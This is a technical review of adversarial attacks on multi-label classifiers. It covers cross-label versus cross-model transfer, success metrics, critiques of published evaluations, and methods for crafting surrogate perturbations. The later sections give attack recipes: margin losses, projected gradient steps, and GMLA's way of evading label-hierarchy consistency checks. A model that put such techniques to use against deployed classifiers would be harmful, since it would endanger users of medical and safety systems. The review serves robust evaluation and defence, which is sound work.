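# Attack transferability in adversarially robust multi-label classification

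## Multi-label classifiers and the two ways an attack carries over

A multi-label classifier is a machine-learning model that makes a separate yes-or-no decision for each label in a fixed list. Given a photograph of a living room, it might output yes for "sofa", "person" and "cat" and no for every other label. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) list disease diagnosis, recommendation systems and autonomous driving among the uses of these classifiers in *Rethinking Multi-Label Image Classification With Deep Learning*.

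Like other classifiers, these models are vulnerable to adversarial attacks, which change a model's decisions by altering the input too slightly for a person to notice. A model is adversarially robust to the extent that its decisions stay the same under such alterations. An attack "transfers" when an alteration crafted against one target also works against another. With multi-label classifiers, the other target can be a second model or a second label of the same model. Researchers use the word for both, but evidence about transfer between models is not evidence about transfer between labels, or vice versa.

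### One representation, many decisions

Most current image models of this kind have two parts. A large network, typically a convolutional network such as ResNet or a vision transformer, turns the input $x$ into a list of numbers, its representation, which all the labels share. A final layer then computes one score per label. Yang, Han and Zhang (2021), in *Attack Transferability Characterization for Adversarially Robust Multi-label Classification*, write this as

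$$h(x) = W\,\mathrm{Rep}(x),$$

where row $j$ of the matrix $W$ is the weight vector $w_j$ of label $j$, and the score $h_j(x)$ is the inner product of $w_j$ with the representation. The model answers yes to label $j$ when the score exceeds a threshold. The inputs whose score exactly equals the threshold form that label's decision boundary. Often a sigmoid function first squeezes each score, independently of the others, into the range from 0 to 1, a common practice that *Asymmetric Loss For Multi-Label Classification* (2020) also follows. A threshold of 0.5 after the squeeze amounts to a threshold of 0 before it. Song, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Label Adversarial Perturbations*, allow each label its own threshold.

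Unlike a multi-label classifier, a single-class classifier picks only the class with the largest score at the last step. With twenty classes it has twenty possible answers, while a multi-label classifier with twenty labels has $2^{20}$, a little over a million, including "none of them". An attacker on a single-class model has one decision to change, whereas an attacker on a multi-label model may flip one label, several, or all of them, and may care a great deal which ones.

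The decisions are separate but not independent. Some labels tend to occur together in the data and others tend to exclude each other; both tendencies are called label correlation. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a device with a screen, which is probably a computer if it is next to a keyboard and probably a television if it is next to a remote control. Much of the field's work has tried to use these correlations. One large family of models passes information between related labels through a graph network, which makes the labels' weight vectors interdependent. This improves accuracy on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can also exploit it.

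### Perturbations, budgets and what the attacker knows

An adversarial perturbation is a small deliberate change $r$ to the input $x$, so that the model receives $x + r$. The perturbation budget ε caps its size, so $\|r\|_p \le \varepsilon$, where $p$ specifies the norm used to measure size. The $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single value, the $L_2$ norm is the straight-line distance between the original and the altered input, and the $L_1$ norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all the values. Demontis, Melis and colleagues explain in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) that a limit on $L_2$ or $L_\infty$ normally spreads a faint change over all the pixels, while a limit on $L_1$ concentrates the change in a few, like salt-and-pepper noise.

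Perturbation budgets can be compared only when their norms and colour scales are known. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a review and benchmark of attacks on single-class models, sets ε to 16/255 in the $L_\infty$ norm, which lets each colour value change by up to 16 steps out of 255. Its images have 224 × 224 pixels and three colour channels, or 150,528 values. Changing every value by the full 16 steps gives a perturbation with an $L_2$ length of about 24 if colour values run from 0 to 1, and about 49 if they run from −1 to 1. Yang and colleagues use the $L_2$ norm on the −1 to 1 scale and attack photographs with budgets between 0.1 and 10, so even their largest budget allows a much shorter perturbation than the review's.

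When there are several labels, the attacker also has to decide which to flip. Song and colleagues call an attack non-targeted if any wrong label will do, and targeted if the attacker names a set of labels to flip and another set to leave unchanged. An attack can depend on the labels left unchanged. *Characterizing the Evasion Attackability of Multi-label Classifiers* (Yang, Han and Zhang, 2020) gives the example of creepware, apps for spying on someone through their phone. Creepware developers disguise the app's ability to record calls but leave the GPS-tracking label in place so that the app passes for parental control.

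In a white-box attack, the attacker has the weights of the victim (the model under attack) and can compute its gradients, which give the direction of input change that raises each score fastest. In a black-box attack, the attacker has neither the weights nor the gradients. They can instead craft the perturbation on a surrogate, a different model to which they have full access, and then try it on the victim. This works only if the perturbation transfers to the victim.

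A black-box attack need not involve transfer. Wang and colleagues distinguish attacks that use the victim's scores, attacks that use only its final decisions, and attacks that rely on a surrogate. In *MLA-CoE*, Chen, Diao and colleagues (2026) built a multi-label attack that uses only final decisions. The attacker tries to remove one label from the victim's output while keeping the others. The attack starts with the relevant object blurred out, which already removes the label but alters the image heavily. An object detector trained on similar data finds the region to blur. The attack then reduces the alteration step by step, querying the victim to check that the output is still the wanted one. A high success rate shows that the victim is vulnerable to an attacker with enough queries, but not whether a perturbation from another model would work. Demontis and colleagues, by contrast, study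 black-box attackers who cannot query the victim at all. The term "black-box" in a test report could therefore mean any of these attacks.

### Two boundaries, then two models

Yang and colleagues introduce their subject with a drawing of two labels, each with a straight decision boundary, and one perturbation that moves the input a fixed distance. If the boundaries meet at right angles, the perturbation moves the input across only one of them, so one label flips. If the boundaries nearly coincide, the same perturbation moves the input across both, so both labels flip.

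To add a second model to the drawing, we use invented numbers. Model A has two weight vectors of length 1. An input lies on the yes side of both boundaries, at distance 1 from each, so both scores are 1 and the threshold is 0. The attacker has an $L_2$ budget of 1.2 and targets only label 1. The best perturbation points directly against that label's weight vector, $r = -1.2\,w_1$, which lowers its score to −0.2 and flips it. The score of label 2 falls by $1.2\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two weight vectors and $\cos\theta$ is the labels' alignment.

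Suppose other people train models B and C for the same task. B's boundary is rotated 15° from A's, and C's is rotated 60°. The input is again at distance 1 from each boundary. The attacker applies the perturbation from A to both models unchanged.

| Model | Angle from $w_1$ of model A (label 1, label 2) | Score of label 1 after | Score of label 2 after | Labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, labels at right angles | 0°, 90° | −0.20 | 1.00 | label 1 |
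| A, labels 20° apart | 0°, 20° | −0.20 | −0.13 | both |
| B, labels 20° apart | 15°, 35° | −0.16 | 0.02 | label 1 |
| C, labels 20° apart | 60°, 80° | 0.40 | 0.79 | none |

Cross-label and cross-model transfer can each occur without the other. When the labels of model A are 20° apart, a perturbation aimed at label 1 also flips label 2. This is cross-label transfer, and it involves only one model. Cross-model transfer occurs when the same perturbation flips label 1 on model B, which the attacker never accessed. Label 2 comes close to flipping on B but does not, so the cross-label flip on A does not carry over. On model C, neither label flips, although A remains just as vulnerable across its labels. If A's labels were at right angles, the perturbation could still flip label 1 on a slightly rotated victim model while leaving label 2 unchanged on every model.

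Whether a label flips depends on its starting score as well as on alignment. With a budget of 1.2 and a starting score of 1, label 2 flips on model A if the cosine exceeds 1/1.2 (an angle below about 34°). If its score had started at 2, even perfect alignment would not have flipped it.

The same geometry applies to labels that exclude each other. Suppose $w_2$ points almost opposite to $w_1$, and the input has label 1 but not label 2. Pushing the input against $w_1$ also raises the score of label 2, so a single perturbation removes the correct label 1 and adds the false label 2.

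The drawing can mislead. Yang and colleagues present the right angle as what follows when two labels have no correlation, but uncorrelated labels only tend to produce it, because the angle also depends on the features. For example, let $y_1$ and $y_2$ be statistically independent labels, each +1 or −1, and let the input consist of the features $x_1 = y_1 + 0.5\,y_2$ and $x_2 = y_2$. The formulas that recover the labels exactly are $x_1 - 0.5\,x_2$ and $x_2$, and the angle between their weight vectors is about 117°.

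Right angles also offer limited protection against an attacker who targets both labels at once. A diagonal move slightly longer than $\sqrt{2}$ (about 1.41) crosses both boundaries, compared with about 1.02 when the labels are 20° apart. Alignment reduces the perturbation needed, but an attacker with a large enough budget can flip both labels at either angle. Yang and colleagues measure vulnerability by attackability, the expected largest number of labels that a perturbation within the budget can flip. High attackability can therefore come from cross-label transfer or from a large budget.

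### The word "transferability" in the literature

In the title of their 2021 paper, Yang and colleagues use "transferability" to refer to labels, and their experiments keep to that meaning. They attack a linear support vector machine (a classifier with straight boundaries) on app data and the deep network Inception-V3 on photographs and satellite images. Because they craft each perturbation on the same classifier they test, their results don't show how their hardened models would fare against an attack crafted on a surrogate model.

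Most other authors use "transferability" to mean transfer between models. Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, and Wang and colleagues both define it as an example made for one model succeeding on another. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks in computer vision, lists transfer between models, tasks and data sets, but not between labels.

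Cross-model transfer has a longer history, beginning with classifiers that give one answer per input. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) altered images of handwritten digits until one small network misclassified them all, then fed them to other networks, whose error rates ranged from 2% to 87.1%. For transfer between two networks of the same design trained on separate halves of the data, the error rate was only 5.9%, against 2.4% for random noise of similar strength. Enlarging the perturbation by roughly half raised the 5.9% to 43%. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), first presented in 2013, described an attacker who gathers similar data, trains a surrogate and uses it to slip malicious PDF files past a detector. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot,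 Jha and colleagues (2016) trained a surrogate using only the answers of a commercial model hosted by MetaMind. The commercial model then misclassified 84.24% of the examples they crafted. The same year, *Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) presented results for pairs of model types in a transfer matrix, a table with surrogates as rows and victims as columns.

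### The data sets

Five data sets recur in work on multi-label attacks.

| Data set | One input | Labels | What a label stands for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC | a photograph | 20 | a kind of object |
| MS-COCO | a photograph | 80 | a kind of everyday object |
| Planet | a satellite image | 17 | an atmospheric condition or a type of land cover or use |
| Creepware | the profile of a mobile app | 16 | a type of surveillance |
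| CheXpert | a chest X-ray | 14 | mostly a medical finding |

Attack researchers mostly use the 2007 and 2012 editions of Pascal VOC. In the versions that Yang and colleagues used, VOC 2012 has 17,125 photographs with an average of 1.39 labels each, Planet has 40,479 images with 2.87, and Creepware has 966 apps with 2.07. So nearly all the correct decisions are "no", and an attack that flips ten labels on a typical VOC photograph mostly adds objects that are not there. One of CheXpert's fourteen labels, "No Finding", is an extreme case of a label that excludes others.

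Creepware is the only dataset whose inputs are not images. Each app's profile combines the introductory text from the app store with signatures of the phone services that the app accesses. Yang and colleagues clip their perturbed images to the valid range of pixel values but put no such limit on the Creepware data, so a perturbed profile may not match any app a developer could write. Demontis and colleagues point out that real malware must keep its intrusive function when it is modified, but an $L_2$ budget on a list of features does not enforce this.

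## Deciding what counts as a successful attack on several labels

A perturbation that makes a classifier drop the label "person" from a photograph but keep "bicycle" may fully achieve the attacker's goal, partly achieve it, or fail. A tester therefore has to define the goal before choosing a measure. The goals and measures below apply to both meanings of transfer, since a tester counts a flip the same way whether it occurs on a second label or a second model.

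### What the attacker is after

Song and colleagues define a targeted attack that flips one set of labels and keeps another unchanged, and most attack goals are special cases of it. *Showing Many Labels in Multi-label Classification Models* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) lists the goals that researchers had tried by then. An attacker might hide one label on images that have at least two, swap a present label for an absent one, remove or add one particular label on many images, or invert every decision at once. Another goal is to hide all the labels, so that the classifier returns none for a street full of people and cars.

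Some attackers don't care which labels flip, as long as many do. This is the case that van Thiel, in *Champagne Taste on a Beer Budget*, writes down as

$$\max_r \sum_{j=1}^{l} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat y_j(x+r) \neq \hat y_j(x)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|r\|_\infty \le \varepsilon,$$

where $l$ is the number of labels and $\hat y_j$ is the model's yes-or-no decision on label $j$. With a huge budget this is the same as inverting everything. With a small one, the attacker does better to give up on the stubborn labels. Van Thiel shows an attack that pushed on all 80 COCO labels of one image at once and left 14 of them with confidences between 0.4 and 0.5, just short of the threshold. The effort spent on those 14 labels bought no flips at all.

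Liu and colleagues added a goal of their own in 2024: make the model say yes to as many labels as possible. They ran nine attacks against two classifiers. ML-GCN is one of the graph-network models that link related labels, and ML-LIW is an Inception-v3 network with a separate output for each label. The data were two editions of Pascal VOC, COCO, and NUS-WIDE, a collection of web photographs with 81 labels. They usually attacked 1,000 images per data set, or fewer if the model got fewer completely right. An attack succeeded on an image if the output reached a preset number of labels, which they raised in steps of roughly a factor of two. On COCO the steps were 2, 3, 5, 9, 17, 33, 65 and finally all 80. Here are four of the attacks on COCO:

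| Attack | ML-GCN: 17 labels | 65 labels | all 80 | ML-LIW: 17 labels | 65 labels | all 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM (one step along the gradient) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.4% | 0% | 0% |
| PGD (up to 40 small steps) | 100% | 98.8% | 68.3% | 99.9% | 88.1% | 0% |
| MI-FGSM (up to 40 steps with momentum) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.6% | 0% |
| ML-CW (trades success against perturbation size) | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

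These were white-box attacks, so the numbers measure how far an attack can push a model's output, not how well it transfers to another model. The results are also hard to compare because the attacks had no common perturbation budget. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, each PGD step changed a value by 0.002 and each MI-FGSM step by 0.01. Over 40 steps, PGD could change a value by up to 0.08 and MI-FGSM by up to 0.4, unless the software capped the total change. Larger perturbations may explain part of MI-FGSM's lead.

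The bottom step has a different problem, which is that some images meet it before they are attacked. It requires only two or more labels, and the VOC 2007 images that Liu and colleagues attacked had 1.293 labels on average. If none had more than five, at least 7% already showed two or more. FGSM reached the bottom step on only 0.9% of images against ML-GCN, which is worse than leaving the images unchanged, so it must have been removing labels.

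### The measures, tried on one image

Let $Y$ be the set of labels truly present in an image and $Z$ the set that the model outputs after the attack. The flipped-label count is the sum in van Thiel's formula. The other common measures for one image are

$$\text{label-wise accuracy} = 1 - \frac{|Y \setminus Z| + |Z \setminus Y|}{l}, \qquad \text{intersection over union} = \frac{|Y \cap Z|}{|Y \cup Z|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2\,|Y \cap Z|}{|Y| + |Z|}.$$

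Hamming loss is the share of label decisions that are wrong, or 1 minus label-wise accuracy. Intersection over union and $F_1$ ignore labels that are absent from both of the label sets being compared, so correct "no" decisions do not count toward the score.

Now take a model with 20 labels and an image that has 2 of them, both of which the model gets right, along with the 18 absences. The attack hides both labels. Label-wise accuracy is still 90%, because the 18 correct "no" decisions are still correct. Intersection over union is 0, and the flipped-label count is 2. Other attacks on the same image come out like this:

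| Output after the attack | Labels flipped | Label-wise accuracy | Intersection over union | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both present labels hidden | 2 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| two false labels added | 2 | 90% | 50% | 67% |
| both hidden, two false ones added | 4 | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| all 20 labels shown | 18 | 10% | 10% | 18% |
| every decision inverted | 20 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The attacks in the top two rows have the same flip count and label-wise accuracy, but one made the model miss every label that was present, while the other only added false labels. Intersection over union separates these two attacks, but it gives the same score to an attack that removes every correct label and one that flips every label, so no single column works for every goal.

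Label-wise accuracy is the most misleading of the four when labels are sparse. On VOC 2012, answering "no" for every label would score 93%, and a successful hide-all attack can't push a model below that.

Over a whole data set, there are two ways to average $F_1$. For each label $j$, count the true positives $TP_j$, false positives $FP_j$ and false negatives $FN_j$ over all images. Then

$$\text{micro-}F_1 = \frac{2\sum_j TP_j}{\sum_j (2\,TP_j + FP_j + FN_j)}, \qquad \text{macro-}F_1 = \frac{1}{l}\sum_{j=1}^{l} \frac{2\,TP_j}{2\,TP_j + FP_j + FN_j}.$$

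Micro-F1 pools all decisions, so common labels dominate it, while macro-F1 gives each label the same weight. Suppose "person" is present 90 times and "sheep" 10 times, and an attack hides every sheep while leaving the "person" decisions perfect. Micro-F1 falls only to 95%, but macro-F1 falls to 50%. An attack on rare labels barely changes micro-F1, which is serious if the rare label is a tumour.

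Targeted attacks need separate scores for the labels to flip and the labels to keep. In one of Song and colleagues' tests on VOC 2007, the attacker had to flip 2 labels and keep the other 18. A one-step attack failed on 90% of the labels it was supposed to flip and changed 0.6% of the rest. Scoring all 20 labels together would make this attack look about 90% successful, even though it mostly failed. Song and colleagues avoid this by reporting Hamming loss for each set. They measure it against the output the attacker wanted, so a low loss means a strong attack, the reverse of the usual reading.

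They also report mean average precision, which depends on the order of the scores and ignores the threshold, so it can be a very misleading measure of whether labels flipped. One of their attacks tried to remove "person" from 100 images and reached a mean average precision of 0.98 against the attacker's target output. On 98% of the images, the model still predicted "person", because the attack had lowered the label's rank without pushing its score below the threshold.

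### What "Hamming score" means in the multi-object papers

*GAMA* (Aich, Ta and colleagues, 2022) and *Leveraging Local Patch Differences in Multi-Object Scenes for Generative Adversarial Attacks* (Aich, Li and colleagues, 2022) train networks to generate perturbations for photographs with several objects. *GAMA* reports its results on multi-label victim models as a "Hamming score" and cites older papers instead of giving a formula. The name suggests label-wise accuracy, which is one minus the Hamming loss.

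The clean scores almost rule out label-wise accuracy. GAMA's six Pascal VOC victim models score between 80.5% and 83.7% on unperturbed images. As label-wise accuracy, that would be worse than answering "no" to every label, and Song and colleagues' VOC 2007 model reached 95% on that measure. Intersection over union fits much better. Exact match, the share of images with every label right, looks unlikely. GAMA's COCO victim models score about 66%, but Liu and colleagues' ML-GCN makes an average of 1.2 wrong decisions per COCO image, so it is unlikely that two thirds of the images have no errors. Intersection over union is therefore a fairly safe inference from the numbers.

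The paper on local patch differences reports "accuracy". This is probably the same measure that GAMA uses, because the clean scores for the three architectures listed in both papers match to within 0.01 of a percentage point.

In GAMA's white-box tests, some scores fall to about 6%. If that were label-wise accuracy, nearly 19 of 20 decisions would be wrong, but if it were intersection over union, the model could have missed one or two present labels on almost every image and got everything else right. The patch-difference attack aims to change all the labels associated with an image, and full success would bring the score to zero. Its white-box average on Pascal VOC was 52.69%, so some true labels survived on many images.

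### Counting only decisions that were right

Van Thiel's flip count compares the output after the attack with the output before it, not with the true labels, so it also counts flips that correct the model's mistakes. In one of van Thiel's illustrations, a COCO model predicts a person, a fire hydrant, a car and an umbrella in a photograph that contains no car or umbrella. One attack flips eight labels, including all four of these, so two of the eight flips correct the model.

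Comparing only with the truth fails in the other direction, because mistakes that the model was making anyway count for the attacker. Let $c$ be the share of decisions that were right before the attack, $s$ the share of those that the attack breaks, and $k$ the share of wrong decisions that it accidentally repairs. Then

$$\text{error after the attack} = c\,s + (1-c)(1-k).$$

Only $s$ measures the damage from the attack. If the model was right on a quarter of its decisions and the attack changes nothing, the error after the attack is still 75%. Reporting that error as a success rate would count an attack with no effect as 75% successful.

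Song and colleagues build the remedy into their definition of an adversarial example, which has to flip labels that the model classified correctly. In their experiments, they attack only images for which the model got every label right, as Liu and colleagues also did for all but one of their attacks. This rule is clean, but it skews the sample toward images with few objects, which are easier to get completely right. The images that Liu and colleagues attacked from VOC 2012 had 1.207 labels on average, compared with 1.39 in the version of the data set that Yang and colleagues used. Filtering individual label decisions instead of whole images keeps crowded images in the test, where an attack has the most labels to target.

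A tester should also report $s$ for each label, because a single average would hide differences between them. Van Thiel attacked the labels one at a time on 100 images with a fixed budget, and some flipped far more easily than others. On a COCO model, absent labels with a higher starting confidence were easier to switch on (a correlation of 0.76). Labels that were common in the training data also tended to have a higher confidence when absent (0.64), so an attacker may find it much easier to add a frequent label than a rare one. Present labels were harder to switch off when their confidence was higher, which is a good reason to count the two directions separately.

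The per-image rate is still necessary because only it measures whether the attacker achieved the whole goal on a given image, but it is not sufficient on its own. For example, an attack that flips "chair" on every image and never changes the other 19 labels has a per-image success rate of 100% if success means flipping at least one label, but its success rate averaged over labels is 5%.

### A success curve that hardly moves

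*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, April 2026) measures how attacks on medical image classifiers transfer between models, but it doesn't separate new errors from old ones. Its success rate is the percentage of inputs that the victim misclassifies after the perturbation, whether or not it classified them correctly before. Three of its four data sets have one label per image, and the fourth, CheXpert, has 14 labels. The study used seven attacks to craft perturbations on four convolutional networks and three vision transformers, then tested them on every model of the same family. The $L_\infty$ budgets ranged from 2/255, which is almost invisible, to 32/255, which is plainly visible.

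Black-box success on the convolutional networks was 75.5% to 79.0% across that range, averaged over the four data sets, so a 16-fold increase in the budget raised success by at most 3.5 percentage points. Success on the transformers stayed between 91.4% and 92.8%, and on CheXpert alone it reached 100%.

Curl and colleagues conclude that attack success is "decoupled" from the size and visibility of the perturbation. In their view, success rate and distortion measure different aspects of an attack, and evaluations in medicine should report both. They also think the transformer results suggest that these models share weaknesses, so an attacker with access to one could fool the others.

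The transformers' 100% is also what one would expect without an attack, because Curl and colleagues used all seven models with weights from ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs, and did no fine-tuning on the medical data. A network that has never learned to tell skin lesions apart will mostly misclassify them, whether or not it is attacked. Uniform guessing gives an error of 80% with five classes, 86% with seven and 89% with nine, the class counts of the three single-label sets. For CheXpert, if one wrong label makes the whole output wrong, guessing each of the 14 labels by coin flip would give a correct output for about one in 16,000 images.

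The paper prints no accuracies for unperturbed images, so this is an inference. But several of its other results point the same way:

- The choice of attack made almost no difference. Apart from an ensemble attack, every method had a black-box success rate between 80.5% and 81.4%, including the crude one-step FGSM.
- The surrogate made almost no difference either. Inception-v3 was wrong 81.2% to 82.4% of the time whichever convolutional network supplied the perturbation, and ResNet-50 was wrong 72.0% to 73.5% of the time. The error rate belongs to the victim, as it would if most of the errors were already there.
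- The ensemble attack did better, at 92.3%, but it combined the gradients of all the models in a family. As described, that includes the victim, which makes it a white-box attack.

Real transfer usually responds to the budget, as it did in the digit experiments by Szegedy and colleagues.

Errors the networks already made without an attack can't explain all of these results. White-box success on the convolutional networks was 93% to 94%, well above the black-box figure, so the attacks had some effect when they used the victim's gradients. Black-box success on CheXpert was only 52.8% for the convolutional networks, far lower than if they had guessed each of the 14 labels at random and one wrong label counted as a success. Curl and colleagues suggest that having several labels makes transfer between convolutional networks harder. But these networks may instead have given nearly the same answer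 for every X-ray, and that answer may often have been right. The paper doesn't define when a 14-label output counts as misclassified, so we can't tell from the success rate which explanation is correct.

Running the seven models on the unperturbed test images would resolve most of this uncertainty, and Curl and colleagues have posted their code and data. Whatever that test shows, their advice to report distortion alongside attack success is sound, although the flat curve is poor evidence for it. The 91% transfer between transformers is also poor evidence that anyone could attack a trained medical model.

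### Label sets that give the attack away

An attack can flip exactly the labels it targets and still fail if the resulting labels are inconsistent. For example, a picture labeled "wheeled vehicle" but not car, bicycle or any other kind of wheeled vehicle is suspicious. *Towards Effective Multi-Label Recognition Attacks via Knowledge Graph Consistency* tests for this. Its method arranges the labels in a hierarchy from the dictionary database WordNet, adding general labels such as "vehicle" to the 20 Pascal VOC labels for a total of 35. An output passes if every general label marked "yes" has at least one label directly below it that is also marked "yes".

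The paper also gives "bicycle" without "wheeled vehicle" as an example of a suspicious output, but the rule as written allows it. The check should also require a "yes" for the general label whenever a specific label under it gets a "yes".

A stricter success rate then counts only the attacks that get past the check: the plain success rate times the share of successful attacks that go undetected. For white-box attacks on ML-GCN with the Pascal VOC labels, the results were:

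| What the attack tries to do | Plain success | Caught by the check | Successful and not caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| flip the target labels, ignore the rest | 100% | 71.9% | 28.1% |
| flip the target labels, keep all others | 99.1% | 94.9% | 5.1% |
| flip the targets and their relatives in the hierarchy, ignore the rest | 100% | 45.0% | 55.0% |
| flip the targets and their relatives, keep all others | 100% | 0% | 100% |

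An attacker who keeps every other label fixed is the easiest to catch, because switching off "bicycle" leaves "wheeled vehicle" on with no label under it in the hierarchy. Cross-label transfer can also expose an attack. In one photograph, an attack on "boat" also switched off "person" but left "organism" on. An attacker who knows the hierarchy can plan the attack so that the check catches nothing. The detection rates cover only attacked images, so a tester would need to know how often ordinary photographs set off the check before relying on it.

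GAMA's evaluation includes a cruder check that needs no dictionary. It flags any output containing a pair of labels that never occur together in a training image. To score an attack, Aich and colleagues collect the label pairs from all the perturbed test images, compute the fraction that occur together in training, and take the harmonic mean of that fraction and the misclassification rate. This score rewards attacks that cause many errors with plausible combinations, but it doesn't measure the share of images that a defender would catch.

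How much either check helps depends on the attacker's goal. An output with all 80 COCO labels satisfies the hierarchy rule, since every general label has a more specific label under it, but the pair check would flag it if any two of those labels never appeared together in a training image. An attack that removes every label passes both checks, because an empty output contains no general labels and no pairs.

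## Crafting test perturbations on a surrogate multi-label model

Once an evaluator knows which labels should flip and how to count the flips, the next step is to make the perturbation. The perturbations in this section are meant for cross-model transfer. Cross-label transfer matters here only as a side effect, because a perturbation aimed at one of the surrogate's labels often affects others too.

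### The loss and one step of the attack

A gradient attack needs a single number to push up. The usual choice for multi-label models is binary cross-entropy, summed over the set $T$ of labels to flip:

$$L_T(x) = -\sum_{j \in T} \big[\, y_j \log \sigma(h_j(x)) + (1-y_j)\log(1-\sigma(h_j(x))) \,\big].$$

Here $y_j$ is 1 for a present label and 0 for an absent one, $h_j$ is the label's score and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. Raising $L_T$ pushes present labels toward "no" and absent labels toward "yes". Its gradient is

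$$\nabla L_T = \sum_{j \in T} \big(\sigma(h_j) - y_j\big)\,\nabla h_j,$$

so each label's weight depends on how wrong the model already is about it. This has an awkward consequence. Take two present labels with scores of 4 and 0.5. Their weights have sizes 0.02 and 0.38, so the attack mostly goes after the weaker label. Once that label has flipped and its score has reached −3, its weight is 0.95, about 53 times the other's. The attack keeps pushing a label it has already flipped and barely touches the confident one.

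A margin loss avoids this. Let $s_j$ be +1 if the surrogate currently answers yes to label $j$ and −1 if it answers no. With a threshold of 0, the attack can push up

$$M_T(x) = -\sum_{j \in T} \max\big(0,\; s_j h_j(x) + \kappa\big).$$

Every label that has not flipped now has the same weight, and a label drops out of the sum once its score passes the threshold by the margin $\kappa$. Carlini and Wagner's attack popularised this kind of loss for single-class models, and Song and colleagues adapted the attack to several labels, as Chen and colleagues recount.

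The margin $\kappa$ matters more for transfer than for a white-box test. In the worked example with models A and B, the perturbation brought label 2 to −0.13 on A but only to 0.02 on B, so the label flipped on the surrogate but not on the victim. A larger $\kappa$ allows for such differences but uses budget that could have flipped other labels.

Neither loss determines which labels belong in $T$. If the goal leaves some choice, the evaluator can use label correlation to choose them. *Multi-Label Adversarial Attack Based on Label Correlation* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) measures the correlation between labels by cosine distance. Its targeted attack picks the label most correlated with the attacked one as its target, and its untargeted attack aims at the label with the lowest confidence. The paper reports high success rates with small perturbations.

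With the loss fixed, one step of projected gradient ascent is

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla L_T(x_t)\big).$$

The sign function moves every colour value up or down by the full step size $\alpha$, however small its gradient. If a value is then more than ε from the original, the projection $\Pi$ moves it back to that limit. The evaluator also clips the image to valid colours. Wang and colleagues use ten steps of 1.6/255 for a budget of 16/255.

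### When keeping one label fixed protects another

Many attack goals also name a set $K$ of labels that should not change. A straightforward approach is to maximise $L_T - L_K$, which rewards errors on the target labels and penalises errors on those in $K$. Mahmood and Elhamifar found in *Semantic-Aware Multi-Label Adversarial Attacks* (CVPR 2024) that the gradients of the two terms often point in nearly opposite directions. They suspect that the model has learned strong, sometimes spurious correlations between labels, so that attacking one label while holding a correlated one fixed produces opposing gradients.

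In model A from the worked example, the two weight vectors are 20° apart and both scores are 1. To flip label 1 and keep label 2, the attacker moves against $w_1$ to lower label 1 and along $w_2$ to hold up label 2. The cosine between these two directions is −0.94, so they mostly cancel when added with equal weight. Along the combined direction, label 1's score falls by only 0.17 per unit of distance. The attacker would need a perturbation of length 5.8 to flip it, compared with 1 for an attacker who ignores label 2. Half of the effect goes into making label 2 more confident, which the attacker doesn't need.

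Mahmood and Elhamifar's attack, GMLA, tries to leave the loss on the other labels where it was instead of lowering it. For a small perturbation $r$, this means that $r$ must be at right angles to the gradient $g_K$ of that loss. So the attack removes the part of its step that lies along $g_K$:

$$P = I - \frac{g_K g_K^{\top}}{\|g_K\|_2^2}, \qquad r = \varepsilon\,\frac{P\nu}{\|P\nu\|_\infty}, \qquad \nu = \mathrm{sign}(g_T),$$

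where $g_T$ is the gradient of the loss on the target labels. The attack repeats this over many steps, and it uses a modified direction when the two gradients happen to agree. On model A, the projected direction lowers label 1 by 0.34 per unit and leaves label 2 alone, so label 1 flips at a length of 2.9. That is half the cost of adding the two terms, but still almost three times the cost of ignoring label 2.

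The attacker could also preserve only the decision on label 2, not its score. A step of 1.03 directly against $w_1$ leaves label 1 at −0.03 and label 2 at 0.03. This succeeds on the surrogate but does not transfer to model B, where label 1 stays just above the threshold.

The projected perturbation doesn't transfer well in this example either. B's boundaries are rotated 15° from A's, so the projected direction lowers label 1's score on B by only 0.09 per unit, a quarter of its effect on A. (A rotation the other way would have increased the effect.) An attack that separates two aligned labels relies on the small angle between them, and two models' boundaries can easily differ by that much.

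GMLA avoids some of these hard cases by changing the target set. Before the attack, it searches a label hierarchy for the smallest set of additional labels that must flip to keep the output consistent. For example, turning off "vehicle" also requires turning off "car". This is meant to evade the kind of hierarchy check described earlier, but it also moves closely related labels from the set to keep into the set to flip, so the attack no longer has to separate them.

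Mahmood and Elhamifar compared GMLA with three other attacks at an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.01, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. The first ignores the other labels, the second adds the term that keeps them unchanged, and the third uses linear programming to constrain each label individually. These are white-box results for a single target label. ML-Decoder is an attention-based classifier. The last number in each cell covers only labels unrelated to the target.

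| Attack | ML-GCN, Pascal VOC: target flipped / also consistent / unrelated labels flipped | ML-Decoder, NUS-WIDE: the same |
|---|---|---|
| target labels only | 100% / 75.5% / 4.9% | 98.8% / 56.4% / 4.1% |
| with a term to keep the rest | 99.9% / 68.9% / 3.0% | 73.6% / 30.4% / 1.0% |
| linear programming | 56.1% / 6.7% / 0.1% | 13.3% / 4.1% / 0.0% |
| GMLA | 100% / 99.4% / 2.7% | 95.1% / 84.9% / 1.1% |

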